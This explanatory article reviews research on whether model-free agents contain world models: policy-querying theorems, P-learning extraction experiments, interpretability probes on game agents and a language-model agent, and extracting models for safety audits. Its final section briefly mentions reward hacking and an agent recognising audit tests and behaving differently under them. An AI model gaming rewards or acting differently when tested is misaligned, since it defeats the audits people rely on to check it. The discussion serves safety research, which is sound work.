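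One reward function is enough here because the observer knows that a press has only two possible outcomes. If a press might lead to any state, many sets of probabilities would give the same average, and the observer would need Q-values for more goals. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with random outcomes, as many goals as states are enough for almost all reward functions. If the environment is deterministic, one goal is enough for almost all reward functions. The exceptions include some common choices, such as rewarding an agent only for reaching the exit of a maze. The values then depend only on each state's distance from the exit, so two states at the same distance have the same value.

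Letcher and colleagues trained model-free agents on a few goals and then extracted a model from each, using ten random seeds. In FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. The agents needed four goals when wind could blow them off course and 20 when they could be teleported.

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. An agent learned to move the arm's fingertip to any of four positions, but its Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57. The model that P-learning extracted from them was far more accurate, with an error of 0.00012. One possible reason is that P-learning relies on the values of successive states being consistent with one another, and training makes them consistent before it gets their overall level right.

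Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies did nearly as well as possible on goals the agent had never trained on. One such goal was to reach a particular joint speed, although the agent had trained only on positions. Like the robot with the stored list of answers, the agent contained enough information to plan for the new goals, but the researchers, not the agent, did the planning.

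Letcher and colleagues varied the depth and width of the agents' networks and found that agents with higher reward also had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. One would expect this if performance depended on an accurate model, but a larger network could also improve performance and model accuracy separately.

In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, one agent was trained on four goal positions and another on four goal speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so the different goals evidently led to much the same model. The models also shared most of their error, which probably comes from something common to both agents' training or to both extractions.

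These results are more relevant to the dispute than the earlier experiment because nobody built a predictor into the agents, but they don't test the regret theorem. P-learning needs the agent's Q-values, its policies and the reward functions. Q-values give more information than the agent's choices, because they measure how good an action is and not only whether the agent prefers it. The theorem's premises also don't hold, since Reacher and MountainCar have continuous states and the agents learned to reach single targets rather than to complete long sequences of sub-goals.

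The most direct test would be to take an agent trained without a model and recover transition probabilities from its choices alone. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment, whether on ordinary model-free agents, language models or agents trained on temporal-logic goals. Richens and colleagues suggest the last group as a natural place to start, because several of these agents already accept new temporal-logic goals without practice. Khetarpal and colleagues ran experiments with a language model but didn't attempt this test.

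### Looking inside networks

Researchers usually begin examining a network's internals with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property of the environment from the network's activations. They train it on activations recorded while the network runs on many inputs whose properties they know. If the probe also succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property. In 2022, Li and colleagues used probes to recover the positions of the pieces on the board from the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained on transcripts of Othello games.

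A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe decodes. To test whether the network uses it, researchers alter the activations so that the probe's output changes, for example from "occupied" to "empty" for a given square, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

Both methods usually find representations of the current state, which is less than the theorem's world model. For example, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites evidence that model-free agents form something like a map in navigation, and describes such maps as close to models of the state space.

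Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in DRC, a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They probed the agent's activations for concepts relevant to planning, examined how plans formed there, and then altered the plans. This changed the agent's behaviour, so the plans were among the causes of its actions. The agent became able to plan at the same point in training as it became able to benefit from extra computation before acting. Its method resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

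Bush and colleagues' result goes further than the regret theorem in one respect, because it shows an agent using what it represents. A search needs some way of telling which positions can follow from which, so the result suggests that the agent has at least a partial model of the game. But finding a plan in the agent doesn't show that it has a component that predicts the result of any move. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because Sokoban is not a communicating environment. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there. The agent also learned one kind of task rather than a wide range of goals. The result is therefore separate evidence that model-free training can produce planning, and neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem.

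*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applied probes and interventions to two explicit world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained to predict what happens in the video games Breakout and Pong. Simple linear probes recovered the state of the game almost as well as more flexible probes, and interventions confirmed that the networks used these representations, with correlations above 0.95. The results show how a network trained to predict can store the state of a game, but not whether agents trained only to act acquire a world model.

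### A language model that ignores what it represents

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study of this kind on a language model, finds a gap between information and action. The model, gpt-oss-20b, was given a text drawing of a 9 × 9 grid in which it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and then chose one of four moves. The analysis covers 200 attempts containing 3,194 decisions.

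They trained probes on the model's activations before and after it reasoned, and tested the probes on states not used in training. They also inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each state. They could then calculate the belief-action gap, which is the difference in value between the best choice, given what the probes decoded, and the choice the model made.

| Measure on new states | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
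|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe accuracy, whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe accuracy, exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe accuracy, location to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Belief-action gap | 0.316 | 0.199 |

After reasoning, the model's choices fitted the decoded state better, even though the probes decoded the state less precisely, so the better decisions didn't come from a more precise representation of the grid. The gap is a rougher measure than the probe accuracies because it depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it. Guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent right.

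Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's decisions. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice usually followed the inserted text. Editing the activations gave much less control, even where probes could decode the activations well.

In three failures they describe, the model chose to walk into a wall although it had correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. It could predict the result of an action but didn't act on the prediction. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate why a poor agent may still have a good world model. The regret theorem doesn't cover such an agent, though Richens and colleagues note that probes may succeed where their procedure fails.

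The study also falls outside the theorem because the model pursued a single goal and couldn't return to earlier states, since it couldn't put the key back. Apart from the reports about walls, the study measured what the model represented about the present state, not about transitions.

### Whether intervention tests assume what they set out to show

Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. Suppose a researcher finds activations in the door robot that seem to represent the battery and changes them from "flat" to "charged". If the robot then bets that its next press will succeed, the researcher concludes that it has a world model.

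The robot's new bet counts as consistent only if it is a good bet for a world in which someone has charged the battery. Requiring consistency therefore means requiring the robot to act well under interventions. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that acts well under a wide enough range of interventions must have a causal model, so a researcher who assumes this consistency has in effect already assumed the model.

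The warning matters most when a researcher assumes consistency, for instance to decide which activations make up the agent's model, and less when the experiment measures it. Okcu and colleagues' edits often failed to change the model's action, so an intervention test can come out negative. A single successful edit also shows much less than good behaviour under every intervention, so it neither assumes nor proves a full causal model.

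Querying the policy avoids this problem because the observer changes only the goal. It also works when the agent's weights are private. The same procedure applies to any agent, whereas a researcher may have to retrain a probe whenever the network or its environment changes. However, the observer has to assume that the agent is competent.

### Extracting models for safety checks

Several proposals for making AI systems safe depend on an accurate model of the environment. Developers could use one to check a plan before an agent carries it out, to let an agent explore without causing damage, or to define concepts such as harm and deception precisely. But model-free agents may become capable in environments that people can't yet model, so Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself. The theorem guarantees a more accurate model as an agent gets better at long tasks.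 They expect that same improvement to make safety problems more important, including reward hacking, in which an agent pursues reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

The proposal is hard to apply in those same environments. Questioning the agent requires expressing goals in terms of a list of states and actions, which people who don't understand an environment may not have. Even with such a list, they would have to ask a very large number of questions about very long goals.

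The observer also has to know that the agent is competent, which is hard to check without already knowing the transition probabilities. Lu and colleagues' filter requires the true transition probability or a reliable estimate of it, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. They therefore describe certification as a "scoped audit rather than a black-box guarantee", and it covers only the transitions that someone can verify in a trusted test environment.

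An observer could instead measure competence by letting the agent carry out its bets. An agent that wins a bet half the time must have a δ of at most 0.5 on it, whatever p is, because the best achievable chance can't exceed 1. But each attempt at a hundred-press bet also shows the observer a hundred presses of the opener. Counting the successes in one attempt would estimate p with a standard error of about 0.05, without extracting it from the agent. Extraction saves work only if the observer tests a random sample of bets and relies on the agent's answers to the rest. Nayebi's theorem on average regret could then bound the average error, provided the agent didn't recognise the tests and treat them differently.

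Safety checks also depend heavily on knowing about rare accidents and irreversible harm, which the procedure handles badly. A developer who checked plans against the recovered table could therefore approve a plan with a small chance of disaster.

Developers with access to an agent's internals have more options. P-learning recovered accurate models from agents trained on only a few goals, and Letcher and colleagues hope their work will lead to auditing tools based on extracted models. An auditor could use such a model to find out what the agent knows enough to do beyond its training tasks, as in the Reacher experiment. For now, P-learning requires an agent that learns Q-values and sees the full state of its environment, and Letcher and colleagues haven't tested whether it scales to very large finite environments.
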